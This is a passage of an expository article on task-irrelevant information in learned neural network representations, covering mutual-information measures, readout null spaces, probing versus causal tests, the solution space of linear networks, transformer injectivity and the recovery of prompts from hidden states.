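# Task-irrelevant information in learned representations and the null-space analysis of features

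## What it means for a representation to hold more than its task needs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as its input. Researchers call this list a representation of the original input, or its features. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to correct the final output, but sets no target for the activations in between. These often carry facts about the input that don't matter for the task. Researchers usually call such facts task-irrelevant information, a phrase with several meanings that are easy to confuse.

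In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers to name either the shape, the texture or the colour of a single object. Each property had ten possible values and varied independently of the others in the training images they made, so colour didn't help a network name the shape. The researchers then froze each network and found that they could still recover the other two properties from its upper layers more often than by chance.

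The features at some layer form a vector *z* of *N* numbers. The last step in a classifier is usually a readout, which has a weight matrix *W* with one row per class and a bias vector *b*. The readout produces the logits, *Wz + b*, which are raw scores, one per class. A further function turns them into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that a researcher trains on the frozen features to predict some property, here colour. Hermann and Lampinen's probes were a single linear layer of the same form as a readout.

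A direction in feature space is a fixed pattern of change across the *N* activations. Many researchers work on the hypothesis, set out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that networks represent concepts as directions. Under this hypothesis, adding two vectors combines two concepts, and the length along a direction gives a concept's intensity. This seems to hold for many concepts, but not for all concepts in every model. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a chosen set of directions. For example, two different directions span a plane. A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace and removes the rest.

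The null space of *W* is the subspace of vectors *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Adding such a vector to the features *z* leaves every logit unchanged, since *W(z + v) + b = Wz + b*. As *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out, any weight matrix that maps to fewer dimensions than it starts from has a null space larger than the zero vector. With 512 features and ten classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits each feature vector into a null component, which has no effect on the logits, and a visible component, which determines them.

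### Measuring the surplus

Mutual information is the standard tool for measuring how much features hold beyond what the task needs. The mutual information *I(A;B)* is the average amount by which learning *B* reduces one's uncertainty about *A*. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It is zero exactly when *A* and *B* are independent, and it counts every kind of statistical dependence between them.

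Let *X* be the input, *Y* the label and *Z* the features, which the network computes from *X* alone. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call *Z* sufficient for *Y* when *I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)*, meaning that *Z* keeps all the information *X* contains about *Y*. A plain copy of the input is sufficient, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes, even though copying extracts nothing. Because sufficiency alone is such a weak requirement, there is a second definition. A sufficient representation is minimal when *I(Z;X)* is as small as sufficiency permits.

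Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, divide what the features say about the input into two parts:

*I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)*

The information that features *Z* carry about the input *X* is the sum of two terms, *I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)*. The first is the information about the label *Y*. The second is the information the features give about the input once the label is known. This is the surplus, which Federici and colleagues call superfluous information. The identity follows from expanding *I(Z;X,Y)*, the information that the features carry about input and label together, in both orders. Taking the label first gives *I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)*. Taking the input first gives *I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)*, whose last term is zero because features computed from the input alone cannot add anything about the label once the input is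 known.

Suppose there are eight equally common shapes and four equally common colours, independent of each other, and the task is to name the shape. Features that record both exactly carry five bits about the input, of which three are about the label and two, the colour, are surplus. Features that record only the shape carry three bits and no surplus, and they support the task just as well. Every sufficient representation carries the same amount of information about the label, *I(X;Y)*, so a minimal one has as little surplus as possible.

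Achille and Soatto relate this surplus to nuisance variables, which are properties of the input that vary independently of the label, such as an object's position or the lighting. They prove that a sufficient representation can carry no more information about any nuisance than *I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)*, which equals the surplus for such a representation. A sufficient representation with no surplus therefore carries no information about any nuisance. When the input fully determines the label, some nuisance reaches the bound, so a sufficient representation with surplus must carry information about at least one nuisance.

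### Three meanings of "task-irrelevant"

Colour in a shape task is irrelevant in the plainest sense, because it is statistically independent of the label. A network may still need a property that is independent of the label. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained networks on such a task, borrowed from neuroscience. The input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green. The correct response is to reach left or right towards the target that matches the board's dominant colour. Because the targets swap sides at random, the dominant colour alone does not predict the direction. Neither does the arrangement of the targets, but the two together determine it. The network cannot do the task if an early layer drops the colour, but a later layer no longer needs it once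 the direction has been worked out.

A surplus property can also be correlated with the label. If nine in ten squares were red and nine in ten circles blue, colour would be a good clue to shape, but a network that could detect the shape directly would not need it. If the two shapes were equally common, a full record of the colour would add about 0.47 bits of surplus instead of one bit, because the shape already predicts the rest.

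In the remaining sense, information is irrelevant to a particular readout if it lies in the null component, where no change to it can alter a logit. This depends on the readout's weights, whereas independence and surplus depend on probabilities, so information can be irrelevant in one sense but not another. For example, a toy network might distinguish squares from circles using four features, each +1 or −1: the shape, a second copy of the shape, the colour and the texture. Colour and texture are independent of shape and of each other. The readout computes a single score, the first feature plus 0.2 times the third, and gives the answer "square" when the score is positive. The score is always ±1.2 or ±0.8, with the correct sign.

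| Feature | Independent of the label? | Adds surplus? | Ignored by the readout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | no | no | no |
| Shape, second copy | no | no | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | no |
| Texture | yes | yes | yes |

The second copy of the shape is relevant to the task, but the readout does not use it. It also adds no surplus information, because mutual information does not count copies and the label already gives the shape. Colour has nothing to do with the correct answer, but it changes the score and would change the network's output confidence. Only the texture is irrelevant in all three ways.

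Unread copies of task information may occur in practice. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a method that extracts a separate subspace for each of two tasks and keeps the remainder. According to the paper, the remainder may hold nuisance variables, computations that both tasks share, or redundant task information. The information a readout ignores is therefore not necessarily noise.

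All of these meanings are relative to a task. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) makes this explicit by defining sufficiency for a family of tasks. It groups together inputs that have the same answer on every task in the family, and these groups are the coarsest description of the input that serves the whole family. If the only task is naming shapes, red and blue squares belong to the same group, but adding the task of naming colours splits that group. Adding tasks can split groups but never merge them, so information that is surplus for one task may be needed when another is added.

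### Present, decodable, used

A claim that features "contain" colour can also mean different things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation, and identify four considerations: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for some goal, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. The second consideration is task relevance. In their example, the texture of a maze's walls does not matter to a rat until it looks for a place to climb out. The other three correspond to the claims that information is present in a network, that a probe can decode it, and that the network uses it.

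The weakest claim is that a property is present in the features, which requires only that the features depend statistically on it. As Baker and colleagues remark, an object's identity is present in the signals leaving the retina, but those signals need much more processing before a simple decoder can read it. In an artificial network, the claim of presence can be nearly uninformative. If no two inputs in a dataset share a feature vector, the features determine the input completely, and *I(Z;X)* has the same value at every such layer. Kleinman and colleagues avoid mutual information with the input because of a related problem, that it is degenerate when the network is deterministic.

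They measure "usable information" instead. For a property *A* they train a small network to predict it from the features, and subtract that decoder's average loss on held-out data from the initial uncertainty:

*I*ᵤ*(Z;A) = H(A) − L*

Here *H(A)* is the entropy, the uncertainty about *A* before seeing the features, and *L* is the decoder's cross-entropy loss, an estimate of the uncertainty that remains. Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information. It can grow from one layer to the next because a later layer may represent a property in a form that is easier to decode, whereas mutual information can only stay the same or shrink. Whether a property is decodable therefore depends on the kind of probe used.

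Low probe accuracy may mean that the property is absent or that the probe is too simple, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. But a very flexible probe can score well by fitting noise. One safeguard in the survey is a control task, which involves training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and counting only how much better it does on the real ones.

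A probe can also succeed only because its target concept correlates with the task label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this in a synthetic experiment where the features held the task's own variable and no separate trace of a second concept. A probe for that concept scored about 50 per cent, or chance, when concept and task were uncorrelated, and its accuracy rose with the correlation. A test for surplus information should therefore probe for colour among inputs that share a label, as the conditioning on *Y* in *I(Z;X|Y)* requires.

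Even a flawless probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the disconnect between the probe and the original model as one of the method's main limitations, and writes that early work largely took the connection for granted. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, to count black squares and rectangles. They ran linear probes for the count and copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another to see whether the prediction changed to match.

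In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vector of a single object's patch with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying that vector into another image did not change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but copying an object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the prediction from one to two. The study covers one trained model and 20 pairs of images, which is enough to show that how accurately a probe can decode information doesn't always match whether the model uses it, but not to estimate how often this happens.

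Information can reach a network's logits without affecting its prediction. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, construct a network whose features hold the label *Y*, 0 or 1, exactly, and whose two logits are 0 and *Y* − 2. The second logit is −2 or −1, so the network always predicts class 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the features recovers the correct label for every error. The second logit also determines the label, which is lost only when the network chooses the higher score. A probe that succeeds where the model fails is therefore no evidence that the information lies in the null component. Testing that requires comparing a decoder of the features with a decoder of the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this on the wrong answers of a small language model late in its training and detected no advantage for the features,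 though with only 20 training examples per class they could have missed a modest difference.

Another way to test whether a model uses a property is to delete it from the features and see whether the output changes. If performance drops, and the deletion removed nothing else, the property mattered. If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive, because redundant information or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns. For example, if the toy readout had added up both copies of the shape, it would still have answered correctly after losing either one.

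These distinctions let us replace a vague worry about what a network "knows" with questions that have definite answers. Can a network that solves its task perfectly still carry surplus information? How much, if any, do trained networks carry in practice? Does it lie in the null component, or is it mixed into the part that drives the output? How does its position affect attempts to remove an attribute, filter out noise or reuse the features for a different task?

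## Why solving a task does not settle what the representation holds

Suppose a network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and must output *a*. It can do this perfectly whether or not its features keep *b*, which is irrelevant to the task. The table describes three linear networks that each compute two features and take a weighted sum of them. All three output exactly *a* for every input.

| Features | Readout | Visible component | Null component |
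|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, 0) | (1, 0) | (*a*, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (*a*, *b*) | (1, 0) | (*a*, 0) | (0, *b*) |
| (*a* + *b*, *b*) | (1, −1) | (*a*/2, −*a*/2) | (*a*/2 + *b*, *a*/2 + *b*) |

Suppose three networks receive *a* and *b* as inputs and must output *a*. The first drops *b*. The second keeps *b* in a feature that the readout multiplies by zero. The third adds *b* to its first feature, and the readout subtracts it, giving (*a* + *b*) − *b* = *a*. Although all three produce the same outputs, a linear probe could recover *b* exactly from the second and third networks. If *a* and *b* are independent, no probe could recover anything about *b* from the first.

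In the third network, a change in *b* moves the features along the direction (1, 1), which spans the readout's null space. The null component is proportional to *a* + 2*b*, so it depends on both the relevant number and the irrelevant one. It depends on *a* because the features encode *a* along (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to the null space. If *a* and *b* are independent and have equal variance, a linear probe given only the null component can still account for a fifth of the variance of *a*.

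Suppose a matrix *A* turns the input *x* into features and a matrix *W* reads the output from them. If changing the input by *v* should leave the output unchanged, an exact solution must satisfy *WAv* = 0, so *Av* lies in the null space of *W*. The feature changes caused by task-irrelevant input changes must therefore lie in the null space, but those caused by relevant changes may also have a component there.

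Part of this also holds when a network's features are a nonlinear function of the input. If two inputs require the same output and the network produces it exactly, their features can differ only by a vector in the null space. However, a classifier rarely has to produce exact outputs, so irrelevant information can change its logits, as the colour did in the earlier toy readout.

### All the solutions of a two-layer linear network

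Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can solve its task. Their network computes features *z = Ax* and outputs *Wz*, and its loss is the mean squared error over a training set. The hidden layer must be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. The output depends only on the product *WA*, so one matrix could replace the two layers, but using two creates a hidden layer whose contents can vary.

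The training data divide the input space into three parts. Relevant directions are the ones the best linear map from inputs to targets depends on. Training inputs also vary along irrelevant directions, but the map sends these directions to zero. Unobserved directions are at right angles to every training input. In the example, *a* is relevant and *b* is irrelevant. A third number that was zero in every training example would be unobserved. *b* is irrelevant because the map sends it to zero, so it would still be irrelevant if it were correlated with *a*.

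Let *r* be the number of relevant directions. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes the best map as *USVᵀ*. Here *Vᵀ* reads off the input's *r* relevant coordinates, *S* scales them, and *U* turns them into outputs. Braun and colleagues show that, on the training data, the hidden layer of any optimal network has the form

*z = Q√S Vᵀx + ΓPx*

The first term carries the relevant input. *Q* can be any matrix with *r* linearly independent columns, so the network can place the relevant coordinates along almost any directions in the hidden layer. In the second term, *P* is the projector onto the irrelevant directions, and *Γ* is a nearly arbitrary matrix that maps them into the hidden layer. The training error does not penalise this second term as long as the readout can cancel its effect.

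The readout has a matching form:

*W = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + (a term for unoccupied directions)*

The matrix *Q⁺*, the pseudo-inverse of *Q*, recovers the relevant coordinates from the features. If irrelevant inputs overlap with the directions that *Q* uses, *Q⁺* also picks up some of them, and *Ψ* subtracts the resulting error. The last term acts on directions of the hidden layer that no training input reaches, so it can take any value. In the third example network, *Q⁺* is (1, 0), which alone would give *a* + *b*. *Ψ* is (0, −1), which subtracts *b*, and the two add up to the readout (1, −1).

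Cancellation isn't always possible. Braun and colleagues require that irrelevant inputs occupy at least as many dimensions outside the directions used by *Q* as inside them. This condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. With two irrelevant inputs *b* and *c*, the features (*a* + *b*, *c*) satisfy it, yet no readout can recover *a* from them, because raising *b* by one has the same effect as raising *a* by one. A solution exists when no irrelevant change to the input produces the same change in the features as a relevant one. A hidden layer with *N* units can therefore carry at most *N − r* independent irrelevant directions, which is a large number for a wide network with a simple task.

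The researchers then single out three smaller families of solutions that also minimise some measure of size. In the table, ‖*M*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix *M*, and *X* is the matrix of all training inputs.

| Family | Also minimises | Irrelevant input in the features | Unobserved input in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | allowed | allowed |
| Least-squares | ‖*WA*‖² | allowed | allowed, if the readout cancels it |
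| Minimum representation-norm | ‖*AX*‖² + ‖*W*‖² | excluded | allowed |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖*A*‖² + ‖*W*‖² | excluded | excluded |

Only the last two families exclude irrelevant input. The sum ‖*A*‖² + ‖*W*‖² is 2 for the first example network, 3 for the second and 5 for the third, since storing *b* takes extra weights and cancelling it takes still more. All three networks have the same product *WA*, so the least-squares condition doesn't distinguish them.

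Within each of the last two families, the training data determine the hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection, so they also determine how similar the features of any two inputs are. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. They call representations in the general and least-squares families task-agnostic, since there the similarities depend on the particular weights.

This freedom makes it risky to infer what a network computes from its features. In one simulation, Braun and colleagues moved small networks at random among solutions of a regression task with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the networks still solved the task. The researchers also used linear regression to predict one network's features from another's. The accuracy depended mainly on which families the two networks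 came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Task-specific features predicted task-agnostic ones poorly because they lacked information about the irrelevant inputs.

### Noise in the input and noise in the weights

Requiring a network to be robust to noise can force it to discard information it doesn't need, but Braun and colleagues prove that this depends on where the noise enters.

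Noise added to the input passes through both layers. If each input coordinate receives independent noise with variance *σ²*, the expected loss rises by (*σ²*/2)‖*WA*‖². This increase depends only on the product *WA*, so it is the same for all three example networks. In the third network, noise in *b* disturbs both features, but the readout cancels it along with *b*. The solutions that best tolerate input noise are therefore exactly the least-squares family, whose features may still carry any amount of irrelevant input.

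Noise in the weights disrupts the readout's cancellation of task-irrelevant activity. An error in the readout multiplies the features *AX*, so the loss it adds grows with ‖*AX*‖². An error in the first layer passes through the readout *W*, so the loss it adds grows with ‖*W*‖². With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is the sum of these two quantities plus a constant, and only the minimum representation-norm family minimises it. Irrelevant input adds activity to the features, and cancelling that activity can require larger readout weights, without improving the output.

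In the example, suppose *a* and *b* are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and every weight receives an independent error with variance *σ²*. The expected squared error of the output is then 3*σ²* for the network that drops *b*, 4*σ²* for the one that stores it separately and 7*σ²* for the one that mixes it in, plus the same small term, 4*σ⁴*, in each case.

When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two minimum-norm families coincide, and only their solutions minimise the loss under both kinds of noise at once. For other inputs, the best solution under combined noise depends on the input statistics, and Braun and colleagues don't characterise it.

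A network can perform well on new data without discarding irrelevant input. All optimal networks compute the same map on the directions that the training data cover, so their errors on a second dataset can differ only through the directions those data don't cover. Braun and colleagues show that a network can minimise the error on the second dataset with task-agnostic features. In this setting, we therefore can't tell from a low test error whether the hidden layer holds surplus information.

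### Elephants in a digit classifier

Braun and colleagues tested whether the same freedom exists in nonlinear networks by training classifiers on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Small initial weights led the networks to learn task-specific features.

The researchers then adjusted the weights of one trained network to reshape its activations for 1,024 of the training images. The new activations form a picture of two elephants when laid out as a table, with neurons along one side and images along the other. The adjustment did not change the predicted class of any image in the training set.

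The elephants exist only across the whole table, so the features of a single digit don't contain one. The experiment shows how freely a hidden layer can change while the predicted classes stay fixed, which is easier than keeping the logits fixed. It doesn't measure how much information the features contain about each digit.

A second set of tests met the stricter standard of leaving the outputs exactly as they were. Braun and colleagues changed the trained networks in four ways:

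- They multiplied the weights into a neuron by a positive factor and divided the weights out of it by the same factor.
- They added "nuisance" neurons with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones.
- They duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
- They changed the input weights along directions in which the training images never vary.

The nuisance neurons are the clearest case of surplus information. They respond to the image, but the readout gives them zero weight, so their activity lies entirely in the readout's null space.

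Across eight random initialisations, the results resembled those of the linear theory. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with altered weights along the unobserved directions. Noise in the weights harmed the rescaled, nuisance and duplicated versions more than the originals. It harmed the duplicated versions less than the other two because the errors of the two copies partly average out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error.

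These experiments support the theory, but its proofs still do not cover ReLU networks. No complete description of the solutions exists even for two-layer nonlinear networks, and the four changes may not be the only ones possible. The linear theory also treats each input direction as either relevant or irrelevant, but in the checkerboard task the dominant colour matters only in combination with the positions of the targets. The theory describes which solutions exist but not which of them ordinary training reaches, which is the subject of the next section.

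### Different prompts, different states

A linear network can drop *b* completely, but a theorem suggests that the most common kind of language model, the decoder-only transformer, keeps such information. This model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer computes a feature vector, or state, for every token from that token and the ones before it. The last token's state in the final layer determines the prediction. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely have different last-token states, meaning with probability one over the random initial weights.

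Suppose a representation has a single feature, *a + wb*, where *a* and *b* are digits from 0 to 9 and *w* is a weight. Any two different inputs share a feature value for at most one value of *w*. There are finitely many pairs of inputs, so only finitely many values of *w* cause a collision. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range therefore gives every input a distinct feature value with probability one.

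The proof for transformers follows the same pattern:

1. Fix two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. The transformer's components are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point, so this distance is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
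3. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the prompts. If they differ at the last position, the weights can pass that token's vector straight through. If they first differ earlier, an attention head, the component that copies information between positions, can bring the differing token to the end.
4. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts. The weights that cause any collision at all therefore still have measure zero, and random initialisation avoids them.
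5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, except at weights that themselves have measure zero. After any fixed number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

This is consistent with the minimal solutions of linear networks. In the digit example, the network that drops *b* has *w* = 0, which is one of the exceptional values. Training can approach such a value without reaching it. If every step shrinks *w* by a tenth, *w* is never exactly zero, but after 200 steps it is less than a billionth of its initial size. The features still determine *b* in principle, but no realistic decoder could recover it from them.

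The theorem establishes the weakest of the three claims about a representation, that information is present. If it holds for a given model, the last-token state identifies the whole prompt, including everything irrelevant to the next token. This surplus information need not lie in a null space. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small modification of the proof that extends the result to the model's output, so different prompts almost surely produce different next-token probabilities.

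### What exact arithmetic leaves out

The theorem assumes initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient descent with exact real numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that one can build collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the analysis to every layer and noted that the guarantee does not cover clipping weights or gradients during training, or training at low precision, which are common practices.

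Real computers also store each number with a limited number of bits, which makes some collisions unavoidable. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them, so there are about 2 to the power of 15,992 full-length prompts. Its last-token state consists of 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each can take at most 2 to the power of 12,288 different values, so some prompts must share a state. But almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so we can't tell from this calculation whether texts that people actually write share a state.

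Nikolaou and colleagues searched for such collisions by comparing the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs in all. The prompts came from Wikipedia, web pages, other text and computer code. Two states counted as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and no model tested had any. The smallest distance in the final layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 for Mistral-7B. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

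Even these large searches cover a tiny share of the possible prompts. The distances tended to grow with depth, but von Strauss found in Llama and Qwen models that this growth largely reflects the increasing length of the vectors. After correcting for length, the separation stayed roughly constant across layers, so larger distances alone do not show that later layers separate prompts better.

Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to four bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at eight bits but a modest number at four, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, which can still separate its inputs, whereas rounding the activations can merge two nearby states directly. Von Strauss also found that as prompts grew longer, the hardest pairs became less well separated relative to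 how much their texts differed.

### Recovering the text

If states identify prompts, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its states. Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this given the model's weights and the states at every position. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. It uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking about 28 seconds per prompt on average.

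Access to the state at every position makes recovering the prompt far easier. SIPIT determines one token at a time, so it needs at most about a million checks for 20 tokens. With only the last state, there would be about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, and no way to confirm the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. SIPIT's success with the full sequence of states therefore does not show that the last state alone is easy to invert.

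Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested another search that uses the states at every position. SIPIT moves to a real token at every step, whereas their method first searches continuously for a vector that reproduces the state and then looks for nearby tokens. On ten-token prompts with GPT-2, it recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5 per cent with 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps. Most of the failures involved common function words whose vectors lie close to many others. The improvement suggests that the failures came from the search rather than from ambiguity in the states. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

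Decoders recover much less of the text when given only the last state. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the final layer's last-token state. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, this decoder identified 35 per cent of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only 5 per cent in 512-token texts. In a separate test on 512-token texts with smaller transformers, the decoder identified 5.0 per cent of the tokens for a model trained to predict the next token and 4.7 per cent for an untrained one. It identified 33.5 per cent for a transformer trained to reproduce its input, so the decoder's limits alone do not explain the low scores.

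Badger concludes that language models' states contain relatively little information about their input, while Nikolaou and colleagues call the same kind of state lossless. These findings are compatible because Badger grants that different inputs nearly always have different states, but counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a decoder with a feasible amount of computation, set at about 96 hours on one type of graphics processor. A better decoder might recover more, but the results show that a state can identify a long text even when a substantial effort to recover the text from it fails.

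Noise widens the gap further. SIPIT's guarantee holds only if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates for that token. The injectivity theorem ensures only that this distance is greater than zero. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a decoder that recovered 94 per cent of short texts exactly from sequences of clean GPT-2 states. It recovered none after Bell added random noise, with more noise on the coordinates that matter less for the model's predictions.

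Bell tested whether adding Gaussian noise to the states of single layers could hide the input while leaving the model useful. The attacker knew how the noise was distributed and tried to pick out the right prompt from a large set. None of the 1,536 noise settings provided even moderate privacy while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate.

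## What training keeps and what it suppresses

The features of an untrained network, whose weights are random, already carry a good deal of information about the input. Random layers scramble an image, but a probe can often still recover a colour or a shape from their output. Finding out what training keeps and suppresses therefore requires probing the network both before and after training.

### Before and after training

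Hermann and Lampinen did this with AlexNet and ResNet-50, two image classifiers from 2012 and 2015. Besides their coloured, textured shapes, they used images of a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. The probes classified each property into one of seven values for the coloured shapes and one of 23 for the letters, so chance accuracy was 14.3 and 4.3 per cent respectively.

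Before training, when both networks had random weights, a linear probe classified colour perfectly from their upper layers. On the letters, it classified shape and texture with more than 60 per cent accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25 per cent accuracy from ResNet-50. Accuracy fell in AlexNet's later layers but stayed above chance.

Training a network on one property made that property easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. It made the other properties harder to decode, but probes still did better than chance on them. Hermann and Lampinen call this partial suppression. For the coloured shapes, they had narrowed AlexNet's later layers to 29 units, which leaves little room for surplus information. Wider layers may keep more, but Hermann and Lampinen did not test this.

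Training can also suppress information that is relevant to the task. In some training sets, shape and colour always went together, so either one predicted the label perfectly. Colour then stayed almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape became harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. When shape and texture went together, training favoured shape. In both cases, training favoured the property that a probe could decode more easily from the untrained network.

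Another experiment used strings of 32 bits instead of images. Half of the bits held an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half held a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but networks still preferred the easy one when it matched only 80 per cent of the time.

Probes could recover the easy feature even when it did not help predict the label, but they recovered the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. A probe could still recover a single bit from the half of the input that was irrelevant to the label, with about 80 per cent accuracy against a chance level of 50. The results suggest that simple facts about the input pass through a network unless something removes them, while facts that take several steps to compute appear only if the network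 learns to compute them.

### Attributes outside the task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, looked for information the task didn't need in networks trained on text and on photographs of people and scenes. They trained a probe with two hidden layers on the last features before the output. They also tried two ways of "censoring" an attribute during training. Adversarial censoring trains the network against a second network that tries to predict the attribute. Information-theoretic censoring penalizes an estimate of how much the features reveal about the attribute and the input.

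Each table cell gives the accuracy on the main task, then the accuracy of the probe for the attribute, both in per cent. The guessing column shows the results of always giving the most common answer.

| Main task / attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender / race (UTKFace) | 52.3 / 42.5 | 90.4 / 62.2 | 90.2 / 53.3 | 88.2 / 53.3 |
| Gender / identity (FaceScrub) | 53.5 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 33.7 | 97.9 / 30.2 | 97.7 / 10.6 |
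| Indoors or outdoors / type of scene (Places365) | 56.2 / 1.4 | 91.4 / 31.0 | 90.8 / 12.6 | 89.8 / 2.3 |
| Writer's age / writer's identity (Twitter) | 45.2 / 6.9 | 76.2 / 38.5 | 58.0 / 34.3 | not tested |
| Identity / whether two faces share a photo (PIPA) | 7.7 / 68.5 | 77.3 / 88.0 | 52.0 / 70.0 | 29.6 / 82.0 |

A network trained only to tell men from women thus produced features from which the probe could pick the right person, out of 500, a third of the time. In some rows the attribute is slightly related to the label, though Song and Shmatikov describe them as unrelated. The type of scene determines whether it is indoors or outdoors (a kitchen is always indoors), so knowing the label helps a little in guessing the type. Knowing one of two labels can at most double the success rate of guessing, to about 3 per cent for scenes and for identities in FaceScrub, so nearly all of the probe's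 success there comes from information beyond the label.

A network's features can also separate groups that were absent from its training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then probed their features for race on images of four races. The probe was right between 60.8 and 62.0 per cent of the time, depending on the race used in training, compared with 62.2 per cent when the training images included all races. Apparently, features that are useful for describing faces in general also distinguish races that were not in the training images.

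The effects of censoring varied widely. On Twitter, adversarial censoring lowered accuracy by 18 points on the main task and only four on the probe. On Places365, the information-theoretic method brought the probe close to chance while lowering main-task accuracy by 1.6 points. Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress the information the probe detects, and suggest that some tasks may be impossible to learn without it. The Twitter and PIPA results fit that conclusion much better than the Places365 results do. Still, low probe accuracy after censoring can understate how much information remains. When Song and Shmatikov trained another network to convert the censored features into a more convenient form, accuracy on scene types after adversarial censoring rose from 12.6 to 19.7 per cent.

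The table has no figures for untrained networks, so it cannot show how much of this information training added. Other results in the paper suggest that training did add some. A network trained on gender and then adapted to recognise identities with 4 per cent as much data beat one trained from scratch on the same small set by 15 points. Gender classifiers trained on images of 500 people also moved further from their random starting point than classifiers trained on the same number of images of 50 people. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that more varied data lead a network to develop more general features, which are also useful for other tasks.

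### Properties that help indirectly

Vision researchers call nuisance variables such as an object's position, size and orientation "category-orthogonal" properties. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, found that some networks build up information about these properties and use it, though one might expect a good object classifier to discard it.

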